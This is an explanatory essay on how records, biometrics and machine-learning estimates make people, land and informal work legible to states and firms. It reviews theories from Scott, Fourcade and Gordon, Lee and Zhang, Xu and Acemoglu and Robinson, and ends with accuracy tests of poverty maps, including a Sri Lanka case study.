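# How AI makes people, land and informal work visible to states and firms, and what follows for power and inclusion

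## What legibility means and what machine learning adds

In the study of government, legibility means how far a state or firm can identify, count, locate and compare people, land or activity from its own records. A salaried nurse in a big city is highly legible because her employer reports her pay to the tax office, the land registry holds the deed to her flat, and her bank keeps years of transactions. A woman who sells tomatoes for cash in a street market and rents a room without a lease may appear in no official file except an old census. Like the majority of workers in most poor countries, she works in the informal economy, the trade and labour that leave no payslip, tax return or business registration.

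Governments and companies can now close the gap by scanning fingerprints and irises, joining databases that separate offices used to keep apart, and using machine learning. Machine learning software works out its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. With enough examples, it can estimate something no official ever recorded, such as a household's income, from a satellite image or a year of phone calls. The estimate may help the tomato seller get a cash grant or her first loan, but it may also lead to a tax bill or a refusal that nobody in the office can explain to her.

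### Scott's idea

The term "legibility" owes its present use to James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott set out to explain why states so often treat people who move around, such as nomads and runaway slaves, as enemies. He came to see attempts to settle them as attempts to make a population legible, meaning to arrange it so that officials could more easily tax it, conscript from it and keep it from rebelling. In his account, officials of premodern states knew little about their subjects' wealth, harvests and whereabouts, or even who they were. They therefore governed crudely or relied on local notables, who had this knowledge but also had their own reasons to withhold it.

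Surnames are a good example of an instrument of government, though few people now think of them that way. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no hereditary surname. In medieval England, nine men in ten might share six Christian names, and when a man gave the tax collector no second name, the clerk made one up. When Florence attempted a census of people and property in 1427, second names were less common further from the tax office. A third of households in the city declared one, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside.

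Narciso Clavería, Spain's governor in the Philippines, tried to establish permanent surnames in a few years, a process that had taken centuries in Europe. On 21 November 1849 he decreed that Filipinos take Hispanic surnames, which local officials handed out from an alphabetical catalogue. Each town received a few pages, so whole towns ended up with surnames beginning with the same letter. Clavería wanted a register with columns for each person's tribute, labour duties, age, occupation and exemptions. He expected it to cost up to 20,000 pesos and bring in 100,000 or 200,000 a year. To enforce the new names, he forbade priests and officials to accept any document that used another one. But the new registers seldom recorded people's old names, so officials lost track of who had owned and paid what before the change.

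Scott also gives histories of the other two uses. China's Qin rulers registered families by surname for conscription and forced labour as well as taxes. In Paris, where barricades had gone up nine times in the twenty-five years before 1851, Baron Haussmann drove avenues through the crowded quarters so that troops could reach them from their barracks. The same rebuilding gave the city sewers and cleaner water, and Scott insists that officials need legibility for vaccination and poor relief as much as for conscription. He also describes its use in persecution. In May 1941 the statistics office of occupied Amsterdam drew a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents, partly from an unusually complete population register. The map and the lists of residents guided the round-ups, and the Nazis eventually deported 65,000 of the city's Jews.

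He compares such records to abridged maps. They show only the part of life that interests officials, and because courts and police rely on them, people end up rearranging their lives to fit. Much of the book is about the failure of ambitious schemes that planners based on such maps. He thinks large companies simplify as heavily as governments do, except that for companies the simplification has to be profitable.

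### Four steps from a market stall to a loan

Making people or places legible takes up to four steps: recording data, linking it to other data about the same person or place, inferring from the combined record something that nobody recorded, and acting on the result. Clavería's officials recorded, linked and acted, but they had little to infer because they entered each man's name and tribute directly.

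Suppose a trader named Amina sells tomatoes and keeps her accounts in her head. Her phone company can capture data about her without visiting her stall. To bill her, it logs the time of each call, the mast that carried it, every airtime purchase and every payment from her mobile wallet. She had to show her national identity card to buy a SIM card, so her ID number is in the company's subscriber file. It is also in the files of the public health insurance scheme, so anyone with access to both can use the number to link them.

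A trained model is first used in the next step. Some years ago a survey team asked perhaps 5,000 households in detail what they ate, bought and earned. Analysts train and check the model against these answers, which are called the ground truth. The software looks for patterns that link the answers to the same households' phone records. It may find, for example, that people who spend more also buy airtime in larger amounts. It then uses these patterns to estimate that Amina, whom no survey team ever met, earns 90 dollars a month. Finally, the insurance scheme uses that estimate to set her premium, and a lender uses it to set the size of her loan.

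If she really earns 60, the overestimate means she pays the insurance premium of someone better off, and a lender offers her more credit than she may be able to repay. An estimate of 30 would lower her premium but get her loan refused. The size of a model's error is therefore not enough to tell who it hurts, because that depends on how the estimate is used.

Machine learning changes some of these steps much more than others. At capture, it makes unstructured material usable. Software can trace buildings on satellite photographs, and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can turn a complaint letter or a clinic note into entries in a table. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) start from Scott's observation that a state has to standardise because it cannot ask everybody what they want, as the answers would vary too much. They argue that language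 models can now partly automate the production and reading of rich verbal descriptions, which used to need human analysts. Their position paper does not test this claim. Their aim is benign, since they want large systems to take account of cultural context, but the technique will serve other aims too. For example, a program that sorts letters by the help people ask for could also pick out earnings they mention unintentionally.

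Machine learning makes it easier to link people to their records. Programs that match faces or fingerprints reduce each image to a list of numbers and score how similar two lists are, so each comparison takes very little computation. Biometric authentication compares a person with one stored record, for example to check whether a woman is the Amina named on the card. A search compares her with everyone on file, so false matches are more likely. If the program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a single check will almost never confuse Amina with somebody else. A search through 50 million records will still turn up about 50 strangers who pass for her, unless the operator requires more evidence, such as several fingerprints.

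The other gain is in linking untidy records. When two offices share no common ID number, software can compare names, birth years and villages to estimate how likely it is that "Amina Yusuf, 1984" and "Aminah Yusufu, 1985" are the same woman. Whoever sets the threshold for a match must balance the risk of merging two people into one record against the risk of splitting one person into two. Simple versions of this method are decades old, and matching records by ID number requires no trained model.

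Machine learning changes inference most. Welfare offices have long used the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's income or consumption from visible traits such as roof material, but someone has to visit the home to record those traits. A model trained on phone or satellite data needs a survey of only a few thousand households to produce estimates for millions. Its estimates are least reliable for people unlike those surveyed, and phone records cannot produce an estimate for someone without a phone.

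Acting on data often doesn't require machine learning, because a cut-off in a rule book is enough. But automation puts officials further from the decision. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, a 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, argues that people no longer need to produce legibility by hand or even look at it, because automated tools can act on it directly. It adds that the resulting picture is only approximate, and that machines can process it but the person in charge can't make sense of it. If a customer asks why her premium went up, for example, the clerk can give her a score but can't explain the reason for it.

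The sociologist Marion Fourcade and the legal scholar Jeff Gordon go further, writing in *Learning Like a State* that governments no longer have to flatten society to make it legible, because categories now emerge from regularities in the data. This is about half true in Amina's case. Nobody forced her to keep books, and no official decided in advance that airtime was a sign of income. But the analysts trained their model to predict a survey category, monthly consumption, and the whole process depends on an ID number that the state gave her, much as Clavería gave out names. Standardisation has loosened for the incoming data but is as strict as ever elsewhere.

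### Surveillance, recognition and state capacity

Legibility is easy to confuse with surveillance, which the sociologist David Lyon defines as "the focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes that include influence, management and protection. Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, adds that this attention now extends from watching bodies to sorting people into categories, and that scattered data may be combined into a profile without any operator taking an interest in the person. Surveillance is an activity, while legibility is a condition that makes it easier. Each can occur without the other. A detective who follows one suspect for a week does not make the population more legible, and a land survey can make a whole district legible without anyone being watched.

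Recognition means that a person can use a record of herself to claim something. The historian Simon Szreter's main example is England. In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's minister, had the parishes begin registers of baptisms, marriages and burials, partly to settle quarrels over age, descent and inheritance. Statutes of 1598 and 1601 then obliged each parish to support its own poor, and the registers helped to show which parish owed relief to whom. In *The right of registration*, Szreter judges that the registers were "probably" crucial to the ratepayers' consent to the system. His judgement is hard to prove because the registers worked alongside cheap local courts.

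A person can be legible to a state without being recognized by it. Uma Dhupelia-Mesthrie, a historian of South Africa, describes two Indian men who left Cape Town for India early in the twentieth century. Baba Bapoo lost his re-entry permit on the way and got another because the immigration office had his application on record. Osman Vazir had left without a permit. He wrote back listing a Transvaal registration, a Free State pass, a certificate from the gas company and a hospital card as proof that he had lived in the country, but officials still kept him out.

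Dhupelia-Mesthrie's *Paper Regimes* (2014) also reports an objection to Scott from Szreter and his fellow historian Keith Breckenridge, who argue that states do not always want information about their people. South African officials, for example, were reluctant to pursue civil registration for Africans in the countryside. Leaving people off the register saves the treasury from having to meet their claims.

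Breckenridge (2021), in *Documentary government and mathematical identification*, regards biometric systems as alternatives to written registration, even as "antidotes" to it, while many writers see the two as one continuous development. A fingerprint file can establish that the woman at the counter is the woman who enrolled last year, but by itself it holds nothing about her parents, her marriage or her right to a stall. A digital identity, an official electronic record with which a person can prove who she is, may therefore do very little to support her claims. Szreter and Breckenridge (2013), in *A registration crisis?*, also point out that people cannot certify themselves. The state has to verify the record, so both the state and the person registered have a stake in it. This leaves open who may alter the record or pass it on to a company.

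State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) treats knowledge of the population as one component of it and the ability to raise revenue as another. Its main measure of legibility is based on errors in censuses. When people lack birth certificates or enumerators do their work poorly, people round their ages, and the counts pile up at ages ending in 0 and 5 instead of forming a smooth curve. A state can be strong in one component and weak in the other. A tax office may know exactly who owes what but have no collectors. Florence in 1427 could raise revenue but struggled to gather information. Local elites would not cooperate with its census, the work was slow and costly, and officials gave it up and went back to the old taxes.

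Vom Hau and colleagues explain that governments also value such records because the same census files, land registers and trained clerks can serve taxation, conscription and public health. In this sense, governments have practised data reuse, the use of records for a purpose other than the original one, for as long as they have kept such records.

### Two ways to get the list wrong

When officials act on an estimate, they commonly draw up a list, for example of the households that will receive a grant. Two rates describe the errors in such a list. Suppose a programme aims to help the 200 poorest of 1,000 households, and a model selects 250.

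| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 140 | 110 | 250 |
| Left out | 60 | 690 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Exclusion error is the share of eligible households that the programme leaves out, here 60 of 200, or 30 per cent. Inclusion error is the share of selected households that are not eligible, here 110 of 250, or 44 per cent. *Targeting in social protection* (Kidd 2013) uses the same divisors. Some writers instead divide the 110 by all 800 ineligible households and report 14 per cent for the same list, so comparing studies requires checking which divisor each one uses. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because this model classifies 830 of 1,000 households correctly and a programme that selected nobody would classify 800 correctly.

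Both error rates depend on the size of the programme and the quality of the model. If all 1,000 households receive the grant, exclusion error falls to zero and inclusion error rises to 80 per cent. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, gives the same figures for a programme that covers everyone when the target is the poorest fifth. If the programme has only 100 places, at least half of the eligible households must go without, however good the model. The book adds that, with a fixed budget, each place given to a household outside the target group is a place that a poor household loses, so fewer wrong inclusions mean fewer wrong exclusions. This reasoning fails where a broader programme would attract more money.

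An error can also be recorded when no one has made a wrong decision. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* gives the example of a family that loses income a few days before the survey team arrives and has not yet applied for help. The family counts as an exclusion error, though no one turned it away. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food aid agency, separates design errors, which come from poor criteria, from implementation errors, which come from failing to apply the criteria. If a formula overestimates Amina's income, that is a design error. If the formula classes her as eligible but the fingerprint reader cannot read her worn thumb, that is an implementation error, and a better income model would not help her.

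### What each kind of study can show

Error rates measure how accurate a list is. Researchers use several methods to find out whether the list helped anyone. For example, they might want to know whether loans based on phone records help traders like Amina.

In a randomised trial, the lender randomly chooses 1,000 of 2,000 applicants to receive loans, and researchers compare the two groups a year later. Because only chance separated the groups, a gap too wide for chance to explain must come from the loans. The finding holds for those applicants, in that town and year. If the borrowers also got free training, the trial cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the loans. It also does not test the scoring unless some applicants receive loans on another basis.

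A natural experiment uses a rule, a border or a date in place of a lottery. If a lender accepts everyone who scores 600 or more, traders at 601 and 599 are nearly alike, and later differences between them probably come from the loan. *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* (2024) applies this approach to legibility in colonial Mexico. The patio process, a new way to refine silver, made local output much easier for the Spanish Crown to observe, and after its arrival mining districts shifted to direct rule more than other districts did. The comparison depends on the assumption that nothing else set the mining districts apart at that time. But the process also made poor ore worth refining, so the Crown may have imposed direct rule because there was more silver to collect, rather than because output was easier to observe.

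When researchers have neither a lottery nor a suitable border to use, they can only compare many places at once. vom Hau and colleagues find that between 1980 and 2010 countries with better census data also did better on several measures of taxation, after allowing for other likely causes. Something they did not measure could still explain the association. They also use histories of Argentina and Chile to show that the statistics office came before the taxes.

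An audit examines a system already in use. Outsiders might review 10,000 past decisions, or submit test applications that differ in a single detail, and count the errors for each group of people. An audit can establish that a lender refuses women more often than men with the same records. It is harder to tell whether a particular refusal was a mistake, since nobody can observe whether a person who never got a loan would have repaid it.

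A case report follows one person or one file. For example, a lender might turn Amina down because her phone number used to belong to a man who defaulted. A court record or an interview can trace that mix-up from the SIM card to the refusal, which an average cannot do. Where a company or police force keeps its system closed, there may be no other evidence. One case is enough to disprove an official's claim that such mix-ups cannot happen, but even a hundred cases collected by people looking for mix-ups would not show how common they are.

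## What theories predict about states that see more

Scholars who agree that governments now know more about their people disagree about the consequences. Some expect grand schemes to fail, others expect more government revenue and better schools, and others expect more arrests. Another group thinks the outcome depends on how well people can watch the government in return. Most of these arguments were developed from studies of censuses, land maps and police cameras, and only some concern machine learning.

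### Simplified records and failed schemes

Scott thinks legibility leads to disaster only in combination with three other conditions. He uses this combination to explain why certain planned schemes, such as Soviet collectivisation, China's Great Leap Forward and Tanzania's forced villages, ruined or ended so many lives. Officials who have made nature or society legible, by reducing it to categories they can manage, must also hold a "high-modernist" ideology, an uncritical faith that scientific planning can redesign social life. The state must be authoritarian enough to impose the plan, and civil society must be too weak to resist it.

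These conditions explain why a scheme goes ahead. Scott argues that it then fails because any plan leaves out most of what makes a place work. In a work-to-rule strike, employees can nearly halt production by following the rule book to the letter, because the factory relies on habits and improvisations that nobody wrote down. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for this practical knowledge, which people gain only through experience. Planners who ignore or suppress it remove the informal work that kept everything going.

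Scott's model case is forestry. A seventeenth-century encyclopedia recommended elm wood for mills, pumps, ship planks and coffins, elm leaves as winter feed for cattle, and the leaves boiled with the bark for mending broken bones. The treasury recorded the same tree as a volume of timber or firewood. From about 1765, foresters in Prussia and Saxony built a science around such volumes. Scott sees the same weakness in single-species commercial forests as in collective farms.

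*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects that Scott's account of failed state schemes is like blaming a wildfire on brush, drought, wind and a committed arsonist. The arsonist stands for the authoritarian state, which the review thinks Scott should have criticised first. Some of Scott's own material supports the objection. His chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism* lists Jean Monnet, a founder of European integration, as a leading high modernist alongside Lenin and the Shah of Iran. Scott also grants that planners who had to negotiate with organised citizens could spur reform. But the objection does not refute his point about knowledge. An elected government that manages forests by timber volume will also lose the winter feed they provide, although villagers may vote it out before the damage spreads.

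Scott holds that a full disaster needs all four conditions, so a disaster on that scale in a country with a free press and a strong opposition would count against his theory. So would a series of imposed schemes that did as well as schemes run by local people. His own cases can't settle whether the theory is right, because he chose them for having failed.

### Categories learned from data

Fourcade and Gordon argue that Scott's critique no longer fits many current projects. High-modernist planners decided in advance how people would live and built to a fixed plan. Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, proposed streets on Toronto's waterfront that would adapt to how people used them, but later dropped the plan. Sensors would have tracked how people used a street, and software would have switched the space between bicycles, pedestrians and priority vehicles. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The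 Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, make a similar point about classifying people. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups, and what they watch moves them between groups and could create a new one.

This answers Scott's complaint about crude categories better than his complaint about lost knowledge. A model trained on aerial photographs and timber sales could learn to tell elm from oak, but not that elm leaves feed cattle in February, unless that use left some trace in the data. Fourcade and Gordon say that a state working this way can deal only with the people its measurements capture. Italian officials have tried out an "income meter" that compares people's spending with their declared income. It may catch a shopkeeper who hides cash earnings, but it will miss a billionaire with offshore trusts, because his spending is unlikely ever to exceed his declared income.

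The two writers also expect governments to become short-sighted, because a prediction from current data may hold only for the near future. Officials then look for the people most likely to suffer from a problem instead of addressing its causes. In one pilot, city health inspectors chose restaurants partly by using residents' Google searches for symptoms of food poisoning, which could identify a restaurant only after someone had fallen ill.

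They also worry that nobody will be able to explain a decision. When a new budget tool cut the Medicaid benefits of disabled people in Idaho, it took four years and a class action with four thousand plaintiffs to find the cause: gross mistakes in a simple spreadsheet. The tool used no trained model, but officials could still use its calculations to avoid responsibility, and a model that even its makers can't interpret would make that easier.

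Farrell and Fourcade argue that people who know how an institution has classified them can object, and may get the category changed. American lenders once refused credit to whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black, and anyone who looked at a map could see it. After the law banned discrimination by such categories, lenders turned to individual risk scores, and some later models used signals as weak as a phone's average battery level. Borrowers refused because of their battery levels are unlikely to campaign together, since none of them knows the reason.

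The argument relies on telling examples and does not compare old and new offices. Many paper bureaucracies also gave no reasons for their decisions. The argument would be much weaker if people found and corrected mistakes in a model's scores as often as in a clerk's decisions under a written rule.

### Better records, taxes and services

The state-capacity view starts from the free-rider problem. Everyone gains from a road, but each household gains a little more if the others pay for it. Villagers can deal with this among themselves because they know who harvested what. Officials in the capital can do so only if they have that knowledge in a form that lets them compare villages. In eighteenth-century France a pint held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil, so a levy of ten pints of wine took more than three times as much in Précy-sous-Thil as in Paris. With standard measures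 and registers, officials can work out who has underpaid and make them pay, and the government can spend the money on services. The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang made this argument in a 2017 article, which is summarised in *Lee, Zhang*, an unsigned set of study notes on Knowt.

To test the idea, they needed a measure of legibility that works in any country, so they used the rounding of ages in censuses, as vom Hau and colleagues later did. Lee and Zhang (2013) add in an earlier working paper, *The Art of Counting the Governed*, that people learn their exact age partly because the state makes it matter, for example for voting, school or a pension. One Moroccan woman without papers could tell a census-taker only that she was 60 and had not reached 70.

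The demographer Myers devised the calculation in 1940. It uses the last digit of each reported age. If everyone reported their age correctly, about a tenth of ages would end in each digit. But some people die each year, so there are slightly more people of 20 than of 29, and any count that starts at 20 will favour the low digits. Myers therefore counted ages 20 to 79, then 21 to 80, and so on up to 29 to 88, and added the ten counts, so that each digit comes first once. The score is half the sum of the gaps between each digit's share and 10 per cent.

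Suppose 25 per cent of the ages in the combined count end in 0, 20 per cent end in 5, and the other eight digits have 6.875 per cent each. The gaps from an even 10 per cent are 15, 10, and eight times 3.125, which add up to 50. The score is half of that, 25, so at least a quarter of the people reported a wrong age. The sum is halved because each misreported final digit raises one digit's share and lowers another's. Scores range from 0, which means no rounding, to 90. Switzerland scored 0.15 in its 2000 census and Sierra Leone 22.1 in 2004. The score can be too low, because errors cancel out when people in their twenties prefer odd ages and people in their thirties prefer even ones.

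In Lee and Zhang's data, countries with high scores register fewer births. The correlation is −0.72 across 49 countries, and −0.67 after they adjust the scores for national income. But numeracy and culture also affect how people report their ages. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari point out that economic historians mostly read rounded ages as a sign of poor numeracy, while political scientists tend to see a weak state.

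The score does not measure what officials do with their knowledge. For this reason, Lee and Zhang's working paper calls the underlying concept "state presence" and distinguishes it from obedience. In their example, Italians deal with the state constantly even while evading its rules. Relative to income, state presence in their data was highest in China in 1982 and Rwanda in 1991, three years before the Rwandan genocide.

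According to Knowt, Lee and Zhang's 2017 article draws on 370 censuses. In a sample of twelve countries, provinces with better age data collected more income tax. Countries with better age data also had lower infant mortality and higher literacy. Lee and Zhang do not present these links as causal, and influence could also run the other way. *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* argues that a census brings little immediate benefit to a ruler who governs through independent local elites. Once he has replaced them with his own agents, he has a reason to pay for better records to check on them.

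Some evidence against the state-capacity view comes from places where records improved but revenue or services did not. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), which examines the land survey of Napoleonic France, argues that in unstable times the effects may not reach beyond the local level. Phillips, in *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, compared government records on schools and clinics, and his preliminary answer to what happens when one of them becomes legible is "not much". Okunogbe's *Becoming Legible to the State* (2025) found that tax notices in Liberia that identified a property's owner raised payment only if they also stated the penalties. These results suggest that the state-capacity view must also assume that somebody with the power and the will to act uses the records.

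### Arrests in place of clinics

A dictator may have both. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, sets out what such a ruler would do with better information. The argument goes as follows:

1. The ruler wants to prevent protest. A protest needs radicals, who are few and willing to organise it, and moderates, who are many and have milder grievances.
2. He can use repression, or he can use co-optation, which means giving people benefits in return for support. Either can be broad or targeted.
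3. Mass violence invites sanctions, harms the economy and provokes a backlash. Paying off individual opponents is expensive, makes others resentful, and fails if either side breaks the bargain. That leaves broad benefits, such as public services, and the targeted harassment or arrest of radicals.
4. Broad benefits require little information. They keep the moderates at home, and the radicals then have nobody to lead.
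5. Targeted repression requires the names of the radicals, and people hide their opinions when honesty could land them in prison.
6. Digital surveillance makes it easier to find those names. Once the chance of finding them is high enough, arrests keep order more cheaply than services do.

Xu therefore expects surveillance to bring more targeted repression and less spending on everyone else, and reports both in Chinese counties. The theory has no equations, but an example with invented numbers shows when a leader would switch from spending to repression. Take a county with 1,000 discontented people, 20 of them radicals. The local leader believes he can prevent a protest either by spending 1 million on clinics or by detaining 15 of the radicals, and each detention costs 10,000. If the police pick discontented people at random, they must detain about 750 to catch 15 radicals, which costs 7.5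 million, so he builds the clinics. Now suppose surveillance produces a list of 60 suspects that includes 15 radicals. Detaining all 60 costs 600,000, so he does that instead of building the clinics.

Three quarters of the people on that list were no threat to him. Arrests would still be his better option with a list of 90 names, so a very inaccurate system can change the policy. This holds only while wrongful arrests are too few or too little noticed to anger the moderates.

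Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that cannot live off resource income such as oil money, because their budgets force a choice. One difficulty for the theory is that arrests give people more reason to hide their views, which makes the information behind those arrests less reliable. Xu answers that rulers will hide much of their repression. The survey experiments in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan 2025) fit this answer, since Chinese respondents supported surveillance less when they knew that the state intended it for repression.

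Xu also thinks that digital systems spare rulers the cost and danger of a large secret police. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes the work of the sociologist Han Zhang, who doubts that information alone is enough. Local police and neighbourhood workers still have to act on an alert, and rulers have seldom been able to tell whether these people were actually patrolling. If Zhang is right, rulers would gain as much from tracking their own officers as from recognising faces.

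Not every case involves a trained model. In 2004 the Venezuelan government identified several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez, and gave its offices a simple program for looking them up. It already had the names, so it didn't need to infer who its opponents were. Xu cites research which found that people listed as opponents afterwards lost about 5 per cent of their earnings.

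Citizens can also use technology to organise, but Xu excludes that effect by holding internet access constant. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) includes both effects in a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how each side responds to the other. In that model, new technology may still strengthen the ruler.

An increase in arrests would only weakly support Xu, because police who can read more messages may start to count more people as radicals. Welfare spending is the better test. Other scholars think that authoritarian governments monitor the internet to learn what people want and then adjust their policies. If they are right, spending should rise in restless districts after surveillance arrives. Xu expects it to grow more slowly in those districts than elsewhere.

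### Whether people can see the state

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. A weak state gives people little protection from violence or oppressive local custom, while a strong state that nobody can check becomes a threat itself. The corridor of the title is the space between the two, where citizens are organised well enough to watch officials, resist them and demand services from them. To stay in the corridor, society must gain power whenever the state does.

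Applied to legibility, this means that the same identity database can support pensions in one country and round-ups in another. The outcome depends on whether people can find out how officials use the database, and stop them. Scott's condition of a weak civil society already contains part of this idea. Acemoglu and Robinson base their whole theory on it, and they argue that a strong society can grow along with the state.

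In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) asks whether AI could help society keep pace. He uses "scrutability", roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility, to mean how well outsiders can understand what officials did, why, and who is responsible. He describes a trap that has troubled American government since 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. Complicated problems call for expert agencies, but judges, legislators and the public then find the agencies too complicated to oversee. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted during a Supreme Court case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

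The law's usual remedy has been more procedure, which itself became hard to follow. The US government recently took three years to change one number in its air-quality standard for fine particles, processing 700,000 comments and publishing a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks that language models could let a court or a citizens' group question such a record cheaply and identify the assumptions behind the result. He also wants agencies to keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of every AI system they use, and to treat some model updates as changes to the rule itself. Judges would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

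His proposal depends on conditions that exist only in some countries. People can use a program to question only the records that an agency discloses, and some agencies, such as secret police, do not publish preambles. Fourcade and Gordon add that a government may be able to justify each decision from its data without having to justify collecting that data. Their remedy, "seeing like a citizen", is for officials to define problems from the standpoint of the people affected.

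A country's constitution alone doesn't show whether its government will use AI in authoritarian ways. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six AI systems, including American licence-plate readers, British face-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. They found features that enable authoritarian practices under both democratic and authoritarian governments, though in different combinations. They had expected a sharper difference. These features included police use of administrative data, gaps in regulation that left misuse unpunished, and users ignoring the human checks meant to restrain the system. The study compared how governments built and ran the systems, not how many people each one harmed, so political institutions may still make a large difference to the outcome.

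The balance view is easy to protect from evidence, because if a country abuses its records, a defender can always say afterwards that its society was too weak. A fair test has to measure the strength of courts, press and associations before the new system arrives. If officials then treated people much the same whether those checks were strong or weak, that would count against the view.

Several of these arguments could be true at once, because they concern different outcomes. They conflict most over public services in dictatorships, where Lee and Zhang's reasoning suggests improvement and Xu's suggests relative decline.

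| Argument | Prediction when officials know more | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scott | Imposed schemes based on simplified records fail, and the worst failures need an authoritarian state and a weak civil society | Imposed schemes regularly do as well as locally run ones |
| Fourcade and Gordon; Farrell and Fourcade | Categories become finer, but people find it harder to see and contest them | People correct a model's mistakes as often as a clerk's |
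| Lee and Zhang | Tax revenue rises and services improve | Records improve, but revenue and services do not |
| Xu | In stable dictatorships, targeted arrests rise and broad benefits lag | Benefits grow as fast or faster where surveillance arrives |
| Acemoglu and Robinson; Caputo | People gain where they can inspect and challenge officials, and suffer where they can't | Officials treat people alike with or without such checks |

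## Accuracy tests: how well machines estimate poverty, population and identity

All these arguments assume that officials' records contain true information. When a model produces the records, researchers can check this by withholding some of the ground-truth data, having the model estimate it, and comparing the estimates with the real values. Such a test covers only one or two of the four steps, usually inference and, for faces, linking.

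### Building a poverty map

A poverty map gives a poverty estimate for every village or neighbourhood in a country, including those no survey team has visited. The method is the same as for estimating Amina's income, but applied to places. The model learns from labels, which are measurements of wealth for some places, and features, which are facts that analysts can collect for every place.

In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Sri Lanka's 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, the country's smallest administrative units. They built their labels from the 2012 census, starting with 109 variables such as housing quality, sanitation and possessions, then removing the redundant ones and combining the rest into a single asset index.

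The team used 2013 records from two phone companies, which showed how often and how long people called, how far they travelled and what kind of handset they had. It also used satellite and public map data on night-time light, vegetation, rainfall and distance to roads, and a neural network condensed each satellite photograph into 128 numbers. The team then trained a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees (here 1,000), to distinguish the 13.8 per cent of divisions with the lowest index from the rest. The model gave each division a score for how likely it was to be poor.

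Because the census covered every division, the team could test how well the model worked where census data were missing. They hid a fifth of the country's 331 larger areas, including all the small divisions inside them, trained the model on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times with different areas hidden. A government that could afford to help a quarter of the divisions and chose those the model scored highest would have reached 83 per cent of the poorest quarter. Choosing the places that are darkest at night would have reached 45 per cent, and choosing at random 25 per cent. Since the chosen list and the list of the poorest divisions are equally long, exclusion error and inclusion error are equal, at 17 per cent for the model and 55 per cent for night lights.

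The full model, which combined the sources, found 86 per cent of the 25 poorest larger areas, compared with 69 per cent using satellite and map data alone and 67 per cent using phone records alone. Accuracy was lower for shorter lists and smaller areas. The full model found only 55 per cent of the 100 poorest small divisions.

Accuracy also varied widely by region. When the team trained the model on eight provinces and tested it on the ninth, it found 94 per cent of the poorest quarter in Western Province, the richest and most urban part of the island, but 46 per cent in Northern Province, which the civil war hit hard. Algama and colleagues suggest infrastructure, livelihoods, the war and phone coverage as possible reasons but could not test them. The 83 per cent figure may also be too high, because they could not establish whether the neural network had already learned from the areas held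 out for testing.

A deeper problem is that the label, an asset index, measures what people own, and a family can own a solid house and still have little to spend. Sri Lanka's statistics office and the World Bank have estimated how many people in each of the 331 larger areas are poor by consumption. The asset index identifies only 17 of the 25 poorest areas on that measure, or 68 per cent, so a model that reproduced the index perfectly would still miss the other eight. Multiplying 83 by 68 per cent would not give a final score, because the two figures concern different units and cut-offs. Every division that the team labelled as poor was also rural, so the model had no example of urban poverty to learn from. Since all the data date from 2012 and 2013, the test is weak evidence of how well the map would work today.

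### Why estimates shrink towards the average

Most models of this kind overestimate the wealth of the poor and underestimate that of the rich because of how analysts train them. A short derivation shows by how much.

Let *y* be a household's true wealth, *ŷ* the model's prediction and *μ* the average wealth of all households. Under least squares, the usual training rule, the model's settings are those that make the average squared error, (*y* − *ŷ*)², as small as possible. At that point the errors cannot be correlated with the predictions. If they were, someone could reduce the error further just by stretching or squeezing all the predictions. Therefore:

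1. The covariance of *y* and *ŷ* (how strongly they move together) equals the variance of *ŷ* (how widely the predictions spread).
2. R-squared, the share of the variation in wealth that the model explains, is the variance of *ŷ* divided by the variance of *y*.
3. Now plot predictions against true wealth and draw the best straight line through the points. Its slope is the covariance of *y* and *ŷ* divided by the variance of *y*, and by steps 1 and 2 that is R-squared.

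So the average prediction for households with true wealth *y* is

*μ* + R² × (*y* − *μ*).

A model with an R-squared of 0.5 will, on average, place households that are two standard deviations below the average only one standard deviation below it. If the average household spends 100 dollars a month and the standard deviation is 25, a family that spends 50 will typically appear on the map as spending 75.

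This matters most when a government uses a fixed poverty line. Suppose wealth follows a bell curve and the line is one standard deviation below the average, so that 16 per cent of households are poor. Predictions with an R-squared of 0.5 have only about 0.7 times the standard deviation of true wealth, so just 8 per cent of them fall below the line. A government that used these predictions to count poor households would get about half the true number.

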